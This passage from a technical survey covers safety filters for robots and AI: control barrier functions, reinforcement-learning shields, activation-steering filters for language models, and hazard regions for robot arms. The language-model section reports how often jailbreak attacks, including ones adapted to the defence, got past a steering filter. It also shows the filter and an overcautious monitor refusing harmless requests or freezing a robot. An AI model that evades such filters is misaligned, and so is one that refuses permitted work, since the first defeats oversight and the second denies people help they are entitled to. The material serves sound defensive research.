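A robot faces a wall while a forklift approaches from behind at 1 m/s. The robot has 0.3 m left before it comes too close to the wall, and the forklift has 0.4 m left before it comes too close to the robot. With α(h) = h, the wall constraint limits the robot's forward speed to at most 0.3 m/s, while the forklift constraint requires at least 0.6 m/s. No speed satisfies both constraints, so the quadratic program has no solution and the system needs a fallback. Stopping would be a poor fallback because the forklift would keep closing the gap at 1 m/s.

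With α(h) = γh, the limits become 0.3γ and 1 − 0.4γ. Raising γ to at least 1.43 resolves the conflict for the moment, but the forklift uses up the combined 0.7 m in 0.7 seconds, and after that no value of γ makes the limits compatible.

Engineers would like to find both types of conflict before the robot moves. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) does this for linear systems with flat safety boundaries. Each constraint on a component of the command sets a lower or an upper bound on it. If those components can vary independently, a permitted command exists exactly when, for every component, the largest lower bound is no greater than the smallest upper bound, with the motors' own limits included. This test doesn't depend on what the agent requests, so a better agent may avoid reaching a state with a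 conflict, but it can't resolve the conflict once there.

Mousavi and colleagues turn the test into a linear program that engineers can solve in advance. The program finds the smallest constants, corresponding to γ₂ in the braking example, that keep the constraints compatible across a whole region of states. Their analysis also identifies conflicts that no choice of these constants can remove, in which case the designer has to change something else, such as the safe region or the motors.

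Wabersich and colleagues avoid the conflict by using a control invariant set as the safe region. From any state in this set, the robot has at least one command that keeps it inside. They compute the set from both the position limits and the motor limits. Their h is 1 at the centre of the set and 0 at its edge, and the resulting constraint has a solution for every state inside. The method requires a linear model and convex limits. The set also excludes any state from which the robot might be unable to stay within the limits later, even if it is within them now.

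Designers sometimes merge several barriers into one smooth function that approximates the smallest of them. Chen and colleagues do this for their five obstacles and the walls of the box, which lets them use the one-constraint formula instead of a larger quadratic program. The merged function is never larger than the smallest barrier, so it is conservative. However, merging doesn't resolve a real conflict between barriers. Halfway between two opposing hazards, the barriers' gradients cancel, so the robot's command has no immediate effect on the merged function.

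### Early and late intervention

The function α determines how soon and how sharply the filter acts. The following times are for a robot that controls its velocity, starts 3 m from the line it must not cross, always requests 1.5 m/s, and has its goal 0.2 m before the line. The filter uses α(h) = γh.

| γ (per second) | Distance at which the filter first acts | Hardest braking | Time to reach the goal |
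|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.0 m | 0.75 m/s² | 5.4 s |
| 1 | 1.5 m | 1.5 m/s² | 3.0 s |
| 5 | 0.3 m | 7.5 m/s² | 1.9 s |

Without a filter, the robot would also take about 1.9 seconds, so the largest γ adds almost no time. But it requires the robot to brake about as hard as a car in an emergency stop, and a robot that can't will cross the line. The smallest γ requires only gentle braking but nearly triples the journey time, because the filter overrides commands well before they would cause harm.

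Wabersich and colleagues recommend early intervention for systems with slow actuators, noisy measurements or strict safety margins. Choi and colleagues describe larger values of γ as less restrictive but "more myopic". The benefit of a small γ appears on hardware, where brakes respond late and sensors are slightly wrong. Collision counts from an accurate simulation don't show this benefit, because every value of γ keeps the simulated robot behind the line.

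### Barrier functions for text

A barrier could also constrain the path traced by a language model's internal calculations. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* (Silvestre, Rodríguez Abella and Tabuada, 2025) develops this idea for transformers, the networks behind most language models. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, or vector, and updates these vectors layer by layer. The final vector of the last token determines which token comes next. The paper treats progress through the layers as time, so the vectors move much as a robot's state does.

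A classifier estimates how toxic the text would become with the predicted next token, and

h = toxicity threshold − toxicity score.

The method adds a token in front of the prompt, and the command u shifts that token's vector. This first token influences the last one only through attention, which passes information between tokens. The command therefore doesn't directly affect the rate of change of h, just as acceleration doesn't directly affect the rate of change of distance, so Silvestre and colleagues use a higher-order barrier.

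The paper proves that, for almost every setting of the attention weights, some push on the first token satisfies the inequality. The classifier's score must be smooth and must not be locally flat at the edge of the safe region or outside it. The text must also start in the safe region, and there must be no limit on how hard the filter can push. The paper leaves the design of the controller to later work and contains no experiments, so it has no measurements of harm or lost quality.

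Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, simulated the filter on a toy transformer with two tokens, each confined to a circle. They compared it with a new version designed to keep h at or above 0.1. Over 150 runs, h never fell below zero with either filter. The median of each run's lowest h was 0.08 with the original filter and 0.34 with the new one, although h fell below 0.1 in 1.3% of runs with the new filter. The new filter also pushed the first token about 56 times as hard. With a small worst-case disturbance added to the push, the toxicity score crossed the threshold in 55% of runs with the original filter and 18% with the new one. Doubling the disturbance raised these figures to 78% and 65%.

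Singh and colleagues explicitly limit their guarantee to the idealised transformer and the classifier's score. Their proof needs a smooth classifier, so a filter for an ordinary one would have to use a smooth substitute. If the substitute's score never differs from the original's by more than 0.03, a margin of 0.1 on the substitute guarantees a margin of at least 0.07 on the original. But that margin doesn't measure how well the original classifier recognises toxic text. An engineer can check a robot's distance from a wall with a tape measure, but no comparable instrument exists for toxicity. If the classifier mistakes a harmful sentence for a harmless one, the filter can satisfy every inequality and still let the sentence through.

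*BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on complete language models. The researchers trained small neural networks to distinguish the internal vectors of safe responses from those of unsafe ones, and used the outputs as barriers. As the model writes, the filter checks the vector for each new token and, if it violates the constraint, makes the smallest correction that satisfies it. With the one-constraint formula, a correction takes 2.4 milliseconds. The researchers tested four small open models from 2023 and 2024 on harmful requests held out of the training data. The table gives rates without and with the filter.

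| Model | Success of nine known attack methods | Success of an attack adapted to the defence | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% | 28.0% → 32.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% | 20.4% → 21.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% | 41.6% → 43.4% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% | 27.6% → 29.4% |

The filter nearly eliminated harm from the nine known methods, which had all supplied training data for the barriers. It was much less reliable against the adapted attack, which searches for prompts that succeed despite the defence. On Gemma, that attack still worked about half the time. Refusals of harmless prompts rose only slightly, but Qwen2's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 24.9% to 13.0%.

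In this system, a larger α makes the filter stricter, whereas for the robot at the wall it made the filter looser. This is because the filter mostly acts once the vector is already outside the learned safe region, where α sets how fast the vector must return instead of how fast it may approach the edge. Raising α from 0.001 to 1 on Qwen2 cut the success rate of the adapted attack from 57% to 3%. But it also raised refusals of harmless prompts from 28% to 77%, much as an overcautious refusal classifier would, and lowered accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 56% to 38%.

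Tran and colleagues prove that their correction moves the internal vector toward the learned safe region, but only under a simplified model of how the vector changes from one token to the next. They don't guarantee that the resulting text is harmless. Their main comparison also leaves out a monitor that uses the same learned barriers to stop the response, so it can't show whether steering the text prevents more harm than blocking it or preserves more useful answers.

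## Shields that list permitted actions in reinforcement learning

A robot's velocity can vary smoothly, so a safety filter can look for the closest permitted command. Many other agents choose from a short list of separate actions, such as opening or closing a valve, and a monitor can remove the unsafe ones. Researchers developed this kind of monitor, called a shield, mainly for reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually learns which choices bring the most reward in the long run. The agent has to try actions whose consequences it doesn't yet know, and on real equipment some of those trials cause damage.

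*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard construction. The shield works during and after training, and it can be built without knowing how the agent works internally.

### Computing the list

The designer first writes a safety rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. For a water tank that must never run dry or reach level 5, the rule is

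G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 5),

where G means "at every step". Rules can also span several steps, for example by requiring a valve to stay open for three seconds once it opens. Engineers usually write such rules by hand, though language models can now draft them from plain English.

The designer also supplies an abstract model of the environment, which lists every outcome that could follow each action but not their probabilities. An algorithm combines the rule and the model into a game in which one player chooses the agent's actions and the other chooses the worst outcome the model allows. The first player wins if the rule is never broken.

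To solve the game, the algorithm works backwards from failure. Let W₀ be the set of states that satisfy the rule now. Each round keeps only the states from which the agent can be sure of staying in the set for another step:

Wₖ₊₁ = {s in Wₖ : some action leads only to states in Wₖ}.

When a round removes nothing, the remaining set W contains exactly the states from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. It plays the same role as the control invariant set that Wabersich and colleagues use for motors. The permitted set is then

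A(s) = {a : every possible next state is in W}.

### A tank with four safe levels

Suppose water levels 1 to 4 are safe. At each step, an open valve adds 1 or 2 units, a closed valve adds none, and demand removes 0 or 1.

| Level | Possible next levels if open | Possible next levels if closed | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1 | Open |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2 | Open or closed |
| 3 | 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3 | Closed |
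| 4 | 4, 5, 6 | 3, 4 | Closed |

Every safe level has at least one action that leads only to safe levels, so the first round removes nothing and W contains all four. A monitor that could only block commands would do worse. If the valve is closed at level 1 and the monitor rejects the command "closed", the valve stays closed, and one unit of demand empties the tank.

If demand can reach 2 units, the first round removes level 1, because even an open valve might add only 1 unit while demand removes 2. The second round removes levels 2 and 3. From level 2, either action might lead to level 1. From level 3, closing the valve might lead to level 1, and opening it might lead to level 5. The third round removes level 4, because closing the valve might lead to level 2 or 3. W is now empty, so no shield exists. A larger tank wouldn't help, because a demand of 2 against an inflow of 1 eventually drains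 a tank of any size.

The designer discovers this only if the model includes the higher demand. If the model wrongly caps demand at 1, the algorithm produces the table above, and the real tank can run dry even though the shield works as designed. An inaccurate model can also make the shield too restrictive. If real demand never falls below 1, opening the valve at level 3 is safe, but the shield still forbids it. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, but only relative to the model.

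The paper's example is a 100-litre tank whose valve must hold each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Opening it at 94 litres would be safe for the first two seconds, but the valve would have to stay open for a third, and at 2 litres per second the level could then reach 100. The game for this tank has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

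### Before or after the agent chooses

A pre-shield removes unsafe actions from the list before the agent chooses. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. They protect the tank equally well but affect learning differently.

At level 4, an agent with a pre-shield can only choose "closed". It is in effect learning in a smaller environment without unsafe actions, so a learning algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best behaviour in ordinary environments will also find the best permitted behaviour here. The proof assumes that the agent can see everything the shield tracks, such as how long ago the valve last moved. The learning algorithm must also accept a list of actions that changes from step to step, which many algorithms can't do without modification.

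A post-shield works with any agent, including one that has finished training and has no information about the shield. If the agent proposes "open" at level 4 and the shield closes the valve instead, the designer has to decide what the agent should learn about "open". A penalty discourages the agent from proposing it again but doesn't guarantee that it won't. The designer can instead credit "open" with the reward that closing the valve earned, which leaves the agent with no incentive to prefer either action at level 4. That is harmless while the shield is in place, but with either choice the shield has to stay there after training.

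Actions such as "open" and "closed" have no natural distance between them, so a post-shield can't choose the closest permitted action. Alshiekh and colleagues instead let the agent submit a ranking of actions, and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one. LEANGUARD's proved repairs of tool calls have the same problem.

Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024), in *Safety Through Permissibility*, found that agents can come to rely on a post-shield. In a simulated lane-keeping task, the agent often let the car's momentum carry it close to the right edge of the road, and the researchers suspect that it was using the shield as "a crutch". In the video game Flappy Bird, the shielded agent took no unsafe actions but never learned to play. Part of the cause may be that this shield credited rewards to the action the agent proposed, while the researchers' own, more successful method credited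 the action carried out.

### The first experiments

Alshiekh and colleagues compared shielded and unshielded agents in small simulations on a desktop computer.

| Setting | Safety rule | Time to build the shield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 grid with four bombs | Don't hit a wall or stay on a bomb for more than two steps | 2 s | Only unshielded agents incurred penalties |
| 15×9 grid with a moving opponent | Don't hit a wall or the opponent | 0.6 s | Only a shielded agent found the best path |
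| Car circling a block | Don't hit a wall | 2 s | The shielded car never crashed and learned faster |
| Seaquest, an Atari submarine game | Surface before oxygen runs out, but not early without rescued divers | Not given | No violations and a similar score |
| 100-litre water tank | Keep the level in range and don't switch the valve too often | Under 1 s | All agents learned the best behaviour, the shielded ones sooner |

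In the 15×9 grid, the successful agent ranked three actions at each step and received no penalty for unsafe proposals. Shielded agents that proposed one action at a time, or received penalties, settled on longer routes. Penalties also hurt performance without a shield. In the 9×9 grid, an unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the shielded agent's reward.

Shields didn't slow learning in these tests and often sped it up, probably because the agents wasted less time on crashes. But the tests only compared shields with no monitor at all, so they don't show whether a shield does better than a monitor that stops the agent. The results are also mostly learning curves, without counts of the accidents the shields prevented.

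### Accepting a limited risk

When no action is completely safe, a shield can still limit the risk. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, introduced this approach and tested it on the game Pac-Man and a simulated warehouse, looking 10 steps ahead. A probabilistic shield needs a model with the probability P of each outcome. In a common version, the risk of an action is

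risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

where V(s′) is the lowest achievable chance of failure from the next state s′ within the remaining steps. The shield permits every action whose risk is at or below a chosen limit. If there are none, its fallback is to permit the least risky action.

Suppose that, in the tank with demand of up to 2 units, an open valve adds 1 or 2 units with equal probability, and demand is 0, 1 or 2 units with probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%. The chances of failure at the next step are as follows.

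| Level | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 55% |
| 2 | 0% | 10% |
| 3 | 22.5% | 0% |
| 4 | 67.5% | 0% |

With a limit of 5% and a lookahead of one step, the shield permits only "open" at levels 1 and 2 and only "closed" at levels 3 and 4. So this tank can have a probabilistic shield but not an absolute one. However, the limit applies to each action separately, so even when every action meets it, the tank has about a one-in-three chance of running dry over 100 steps.

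A longer lookahead doesn't fully solve this problem, as Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. Suppose a robot can repeatedly choose between a safe detour and a shortcut with a 5% chance of a crash. The shield permits the shortcut each time because it calculates the risk as if the robot will take only detours afterwards. If the robot takes 20 shortcuts, its chance of crashing is 64%.

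To limit the total risk, a shield must account for the agent's risks over a whole task. Heck and colleagues prove that even then, no shield can both guarantee a limit between 0 and 100% and leave every sufficiently safe agent alone. For example, suppose the limit is 50% and a robot enters one of two rooms at random, each with a safe action and a fatal one. A robot that would choose the fatal action in only one room is within the limit, but one that would choose it in both is not. On any single run, the shield observes the robot in only one room, so it can't distinguish between the two types. It must either interfere with some acceptable robots or let some unacceptable ones through.

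Heck and colleagues therefore settle for a shield that keeps the chance of failure within the limit and permits as many actions as it can. The shield starts with a list of only the safest actions and considers the others one at a time. It adds an action only if even the most reckless agent following the longer list would stay within the limit. They tested this on a simulated delivery drone with the limit set at 20%.

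| Shield | Chance of failure | Share of the drone's choices permitted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Absolute | 0% | 20.7% |
| Limit on the added risk of each action | 24.0% | 100% |
| New shield, built while the drone operates | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| New shield, built from earlier records | 20.0% | 65.6% |

The usual probabilistic shield never intervened and failed to meet the limit, while the absolute shield blocked about four-fifths of the drone's choices. The new shields met the limit and permitted far more choices than the absolute shield. When the drone acted at random, the new shields and the absolute shield both permitted about 72% of its choices. The comparison counts permitted choices rather than completed deliveries, so the effect on abandoned tasks is uncertain.

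### Learning the model as well

If no model of the environment is available, the shield can learn one from the agent's experience. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022), the shield records what follows each sequence of actions and merges situations that have behaved alike for long enough. If turning left caused a crash in one of the merged situations, the shield forbids it in all of them. It treats untried actions as safe so that the agent can explore, which means it generally can't prevent the first accident of a given kind. The safety guarantee holds only in the limit, after the agent has tried every available action in sufficiently long episodes, and only if the environment has no hidden randomness.

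In tests on seven simulated tasks, with 30 runs each, this shield always reduced the number of training episodes with unsafe behaviour. In a car-racing game, the reduction was about 77%. In a grid shared with another robot, the number fell only from 6,996 to 5,623. The trained agent was safe in 73% of test episodes there, compared with 80% for an agent trained without a shield. Waga and colleagues suspect that the merging had also ruled out useful moves. In a taxi task, the shield raised the share of safe test episodes from 57% to 100%.

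In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume the designer knows which outcomes are possible but not how likely each one is. Their shield estimates a range for each probability and narrows it as data arrive. If an action's risk is somewhere between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield forbids the action and an optimistic one permits it.

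The cautious shield may forbid a safe action only because it has little data about it, and it gets no more data while the action is forbidden. This is the conflict between exploration and exploitation, which Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) describe in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* as a core concept of the field. To get around this, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent ignore the shield on about 5% of training steps and pick any action at random. This helped the agent find better routes in two of their five test environments, but it leaves those steps unprotected.

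The results also show how much the lookahead matters. In one environment, the agent earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well and must not fall in.

| Steps the shield looks ahead | Unsafe episodes after training | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 50 | 13.2% | 19.36 |
| 100 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

Without a shield, the agent earned an average reward of 30.35 but fell in during 99.2% of episodes. With a shield that knew the true probabilities, the average reward was 19.86 and 4.5% of episodes were unsafe. The learned shield with a 100-step lookahead was about as safe but allowed less than half that reward, and this difference is roughly the effect of not knowing the probabilities. In another environment, the agent chose between a safe road and a more rewarding road with a delayed danger, each 100 steps long. Shields with a lookahead of 75 steps or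 less let the agent take the dangerous road, and 40.1% of episodes ended in failure. No episodes ended in failure with a 100-step lookahead.

The strength of the guarantee depends on how the shield estimates the ranges. One of the tested methods produces ranges that contain all the true probabilities with a chosen level of confidence, but it needs a lot of data. The default method learns faster but does not guarantee this. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses one set of data to propose a larger safe region and another to test it, and changes the shield only if the proposal passes.

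### Making shields easier to use

Shields remain rare in reinforcement-learning research despite years of theory. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to two barriers. First, most reinforcement-learning code is in Python, but researchers had to run Pranger and Könighofer's shield-building program, Tempest, from the command line and convert its output themselves. Second, someone has to describe the environment in a specialised language called PRISM and decide which details are irrelevant to safety.

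Their Python library, TempestPy, addresses the first barrier. A user supplies a PRISM model, a question such as "what is the lowest probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps?", and a risk limit. The library calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and then gives the agent a list of permitted actions at each step. The user must also write a function that translates the agent's observations into states of the model. A mistake in this function would give the agent the list for the wrong state.

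To address the second barrier, Pranger and Könighofer offer MiniGridSafe, a set of grid worlds with slippery tiles and moving opponents. MiniGridSafe generates the PRISM model automatically and needs no translation function. They trained agents in two of these worlds, with five runs for each setting.

- **Slippery cliff:** The agent has to reach a goal without slipping into lava. With risk limits of 1% and 0.1%, shielded agents earned high rewards early and rarely fell in. The unshielded agent also learned to reach the goal reasonably well, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training.
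- **Patrolling opponent:** The agent has to reach a goal without being caught. The shield allowed no risk and assumed that the opponent would always make the worst possible move, although it really followed a fixed route. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent. The unshielded agent earned little reward, and the opponent kept catching it.

In the second world, the shield improved both safety and task completion, because the agent no longer had to learn to avoid capture, which was the hard part of the task. But automatic modelling works only for worlds that MiniGridSafe defines. TempestPy also stores every state individually, which limits it to small environments, much as table size limits the number of inputs ACAS Xa can use.

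### If you can build the model, why learn?

One objection to shields is that anyone who can model an environment well enough to build one could apparently use the model to calculate the best behaviour and skip the learning. This is largely true for the grid worlds. Alshiekh and colleagues built their grid shields from exact models, and MiniGridSafe generates a full description of each world. An ordinary planning algorithm could find the best route in either, so these experiments are weak evidence that shields are useful where learning is necessary.

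The objection is less convincing when safety depends on only a small part of the environment. The shield for the 100-litre tank needs a model of only the water level and the valve. The agent's task is to save energy, and the designer doesn't know how the heater's energy consumption varies with the water level. In Seaquest, the agent learned to play from images of the screen, while the shield used only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board. Neither shield's model contains enough information to solve the agent's task.

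Even with a perfect model, an agent may not find the best behaviour, because searching all possible futures can take far too long. Searching a few steps ahead for safety violations is much easier. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) built shields for Atari games using only the emulator that runs the games. They wrote 42 safety properties for 31 games and found that the best available agents violated most of them. Their shield uses the emulator to search a limited number of steps ahead for violations, which improved the agents' overall safety.

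For physical systems, the effort of building a model is a serious problem. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for an approximate model the main downside of their method and argue that it is unavoidable. Politowicz and colleagues try to avoid it by specifying forbidden actions directly. In their lane-keeping task, once the car is more than halfway from the centre of the road to the edge, it may not steer further toward that edge. If the agent tries, the shield steers by the same amount in the opposite direction. The agent learned the task in 40 episodes, much faster than without a shield. But because the rule doesn't account for later steps, it guarantees safety for only one step, as Politowicz and colleagues acknowledge. A car already moving too fast toward the edge can leave the road without ever taking a forbidden action.

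## Regions a robot arm must avoid

Someone has to write down the safe region for a barrier function or the rule for a shield. In a kitchen this quickly becomes impractical, because whether a place is dangerous depends on what the robot is holding. The arm can safely carry a dry sponge over a laptop, but not a full cup of water. Several recent monitors therefore use language and vision models to identify the hazards in a scene and convert each one into a region the arm must avoid.

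### From a cup and a laptop to a forbidden column

In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2025), Brunke, Zhang and colleagues built such a monitor for a robot arm. Before the arm moves, a camera that records colour and depth takes 50 to 200 pictures of the scene. Software separates each picture into objects, merges the views of each object into a cloud of 3D points, and gives the object the closest label from a list of categories, such as "laptop" or "book". The result is a labelled 3D map of the scene.

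A language model, GPT-4o, then receives a description of the scene, the name of the held object and the name of one object on the map. It answers three kinds of question:

- Is a particular spatial relation between the two objects unsafe? The system covers 12 relations, including "above", "under" and "around".
- Should the arm be more cautious near this object?
- May the arm rotate what it is holding?

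For a cup of water and a laptop, the model classifies "above" as an unsafe relation and outputs that the arm should move cautiously and must not rotate the cup. The system queries the model several times about each relation separately and uses the majority answer.

Each unsafe relation then defines a region. For "above", the software copies the laptop's points, places the copies higher than the arm can reach, and fits a smooth surface around both sets. The laptop now has a forbidden column standing on it. The surface can be an ellipsoid or something closer to a box. For an ellipsoid centred at the origin, the formula is

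g(x, y, z) = (x/a)² + (y/b)² + (z/c)²,

where a, b and c are its half-widths. On the surface g is 1, and outside it g is larger, so h = g − 1 can serve as a control barrier function. A quadratic program adjusts the requested joint speeds 45 times a second, and also keeps the arm from hitting objects or itself.

The answer about caution changes α, which limits how fast h may fall. In one demonstration, the normal setting was α(h) = h² and the cautious one was h²/4. When h is 1, it can fall by at most 1 per second under the normal setting and 0.25 per second under the cautious one, so the arm approaches the column more slowly under the cautious setting.

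Brunke and colleagues add a penalty for tilting to the quantity that the program minimises, because a strict limit on rotation could leave the program without a solution. The filter can still tilt the cup if the other constraints require it. In their test, the median rotation speed was 75% lower with a cup of water than with a dry sponge.

### Candles, balloons and unnecessary rules

To test the filter, people steered a real arm by remote control through three scenes, for a total of 40 runs per method. The table gives the average share of time that the arm violated at least one constraint, for five of the eight combinations.

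| Held object | Nearby objects | No filter | Collision filter only | Filter with the language model's constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry sponge | Books | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Cup of water | Books | 70.4% | 65.0% | 0% |
| Cup of water | Laptop and books | 59.4% | 41.9% | 0% |
| Lit candle | Balloons and paper towel | 50.3% | 49.9% | 0% |
| Knife | Balloons and paper towel | 49.1% | 30.9% | 0% |

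The collision filter gave almost no protection against the candle, because a flame can burst a balloon without the candle touching it. In a real kitchen, the full filter also stopped learned controllers from putting a metal cup in a microwave or a spray can on a stove.

The zeros show that the arm obeyed the language model's constraints, not that those constraints were right. Brunke and colleagues checked the constraints separately, against more than 50 that they considered correct. When GPT-4o had to list every constraint at once, it found 78% of the correct ones, but only 29% of its answers were right. When it answered one question at a time, these figures rose to 99% and 60%. The second method therefore rarely misses a hazard, but two in five of its constraints are unnecessary, and each of those can block space the arm might need. The researchers also adjusted the prompt until it was accurate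 enough on their validation data, so the model may make more errors in an unfamiliar kitchen.

Unnecessary regions could make the arm abandon tasks, but the only evidence on this is a user study with a single task, transporting a bottle. The filter evidently didn't slow people down, since they completed 132 transports per hour with it and 120 without it. Violations fell from 5% of the time to zero with the filter. None of these experiments included a monitor that stops the arm, so they can't show how avoiding regions compares with stopping the arm.

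### A hot pan near a child

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where blocking a plan could be dangerous. A household robot is carrying a hot pan from the stove to the counter when a child walks toward its path. A monitor with the fixed rule "hot object near child" rejects the plan, and the robot freezes while still holding the pan. The case and the numbers that follow are illustrative, not experimental results.

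The proposed alternative is to convert the hazard into a keep-out region that moves with the child. The region would extend 0.3 m from the child for an ordinary object, enough to avoid a collision, but it extends 1.0 m for the hot pan. The robot slows down, takes another route and puts the pan down farther away. The monitor rejects the plan or asks a person only if the robot can't keep that distance.

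Stopping the arm isn't safe here, because the child can walk into a stationary pan. The keep-out region avoids this if the monitor tracks the child continuously and the robot can move away fast enough. The system that Brunke and colleagues tested couldn't track the child, because it assumes a static scene apart from the object the arm is moving.

Kim and colleagues also warn that "conservatism stacks" when several modules each apply their own strictest margin. Suppose the only free part of the counter is 1.3 m from the child, which is outside the 1.0 m region the robot must avoid. If the vision module adds 0.2 m for uncertainty in the child's position, and the motion filter adds its usual 0.3 m for collisions, the required distance becomes 1.5 m and the robot has nowhere to put the pan. Each margin is reasonable alone, but the 1.0 m already included room to avoid a collision, so the total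 allows for that risk twice.

As a remedy, Kim and colleagues propose that the modules coordinate. The module that judges the plan would approve it on condition that the motion filter can maintain the required distance, and would reject it only if the filter reports that it can't. They argue for this design but don't test it.

### Collisions and completed tasks

The next group of tests uses vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that map camera images and a written instruction directly to movements. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety layer called AEGIS to one of these models, π0.5, without retraining it. A separate vision-language model takes the instruction and an image and outputs the name of the one object most likely to be in the way, such as "red milk carton". A detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras supply its 3D points. AEGIS encloses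 these points in the smallest ellipsoid that fits, puts another ellipsoid around the gripper, and uses a barrier filter to keep the two apart.

Hu and colleagues also created a benchmark, SafeLIBERO, because the robot seldom hit anything in the existing simulated tasks. It adds an obstacle to each of 16 tasks, either near the target object or in the arm's path, and has 1,600 runs. A collision doesn't end the run, so an arm that knocks over a wine bottle can still succeed.

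An obstacle can also move after the monitor has located it. Querying a vision-language model at every step would take too long, so filters like AEGIS typically locate obstacles once, at the start. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the query with a signal from inside π0.5. Attention heads control which parts of a model's input influence its output, and one of π0.5's heads concentrates on the object the arm is about to approach. The paper's filter reads this head at every step and treats every other object as an obstacle. A tracker updates the obstacles' positions 20 times a second.

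The table gives the rates without and with each filter.

| Filter | Test | Runs with a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | Gripper changes position only | 81.3% → 22.1% | 50.9% → 68.1% |
| AEGIS | Gripper also rotates | 82.9% → 31.1% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| Attention-guided | Static obstacles | 82.3% → 27.4% | 56.4% → 69.3% |
| Attention-guided | Moving obstacles | 76.3% → 26.9% | 69.4% → 69.1% |

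Collisions fell by well over half in every test. With static obstacles, the arm also completed more tasks. Hu and colleagues explain that an unfiltered arm often knocks over an obstacle, which then hides the target. By preventing collisions, the filters also helped the arm complete its task. A monitor that halted the arm before contact could have prevented the same collisions, but neither team tested one, so the gain in completed tasks is only relative to having no monitor.

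Park and colleagues also report how often the arm completed its task without any collision. With static obstacles, their attention-guided filter raised this rate from 15.8% to 56.8%. A filter that fixed the obstacle's position at the start reached 59.4%, though it used the exact position from the simulator. When the obstacles moved, the fixed filter reached only 25.5%, compared with 55.8% for the attention-guided one.

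### When corrections lead the arm astray

The filters did worst on SafeLIBERO's long tasks, which have several stages. With a gripper that could rotate, AEGIS cut collisions on these tasks from 83.5% to 40.2% of runs, but also lowered task completion from 54.3% to 46.3%. The attention-guided filter lowered completion on long tasks from 52.8% to 42.0% with static obstacles, and from 63.5% to 45.5% with moving ones.

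Some of this loss was warranted, because many of the tasks the arm completed without the filter involved a collision. With Park and colleagues' filter, the share of long tasks completed without a collision roughly doubled, from 14.0% to 29.5% with static obstacles and from 18.0% to 34.5% with moving ones. The filtered arm still failed at many tasks that it could have finished safely.

Hu and colleagues attribute such failures to the filter's corrections. To avoid an obstacle, the filter may lift the gripper to a height that rarely occurs in π0.5's training data. The model's movements can then become erratic, and the arm may never return to its task. This has more chances to happen during a long task.

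One solution is to correct the movement while the model is still generating it. π0.5 plans ten movements at a time, starting from random numbers and refining them over ten rounds. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) describes a method that predicts the gripper's path after each round. If the path comes too close to an obstacle, the method makes the smallest change that satisfies the barrier condition at every point. The model refines the corrected plan in the next round, so it can adapt the other movements to the change, and the arm can begin to turn well before it reaches the obstacle.

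This method completed 76.8% of long tasks with a gripper that didn't rotate, compared with 43.8% for AEGIS and 35.8% without a filter. Over all tasks, it completed 81.6% and had collisions in 17.2% of runs. However, English and colleagues took the obstacles' positions from the simulator, while their AEGIS figures match the published results, for which AEGIS had to find the obstacles with cameras. Better information may explain some of the difference, but probably not most of the gain on long tasks, where the two methods had similar collision rates.

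### Training with the constraint in place

*ActSafeGuard* (Ma, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applies the constraint during training as well. It also acts on each round of refinement. Suppose a round would turn two joints by 0.3 radians each, but the first joint is only 0.2 radians from its limit. Clipping would give (0.2, 0.3), which changes the direction of the movement. ActSafeGuard keeps the direction by scaling the whole step by two-thirds, to (0.2, 0.2).

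The same scaling happens in training. If a step would cross a limit, making it longer doesn't change the result, because the scaling cuts it back to the same point. The model can reduce the error only by changing the step's direction, so it learns to move along the limit instead of into it.

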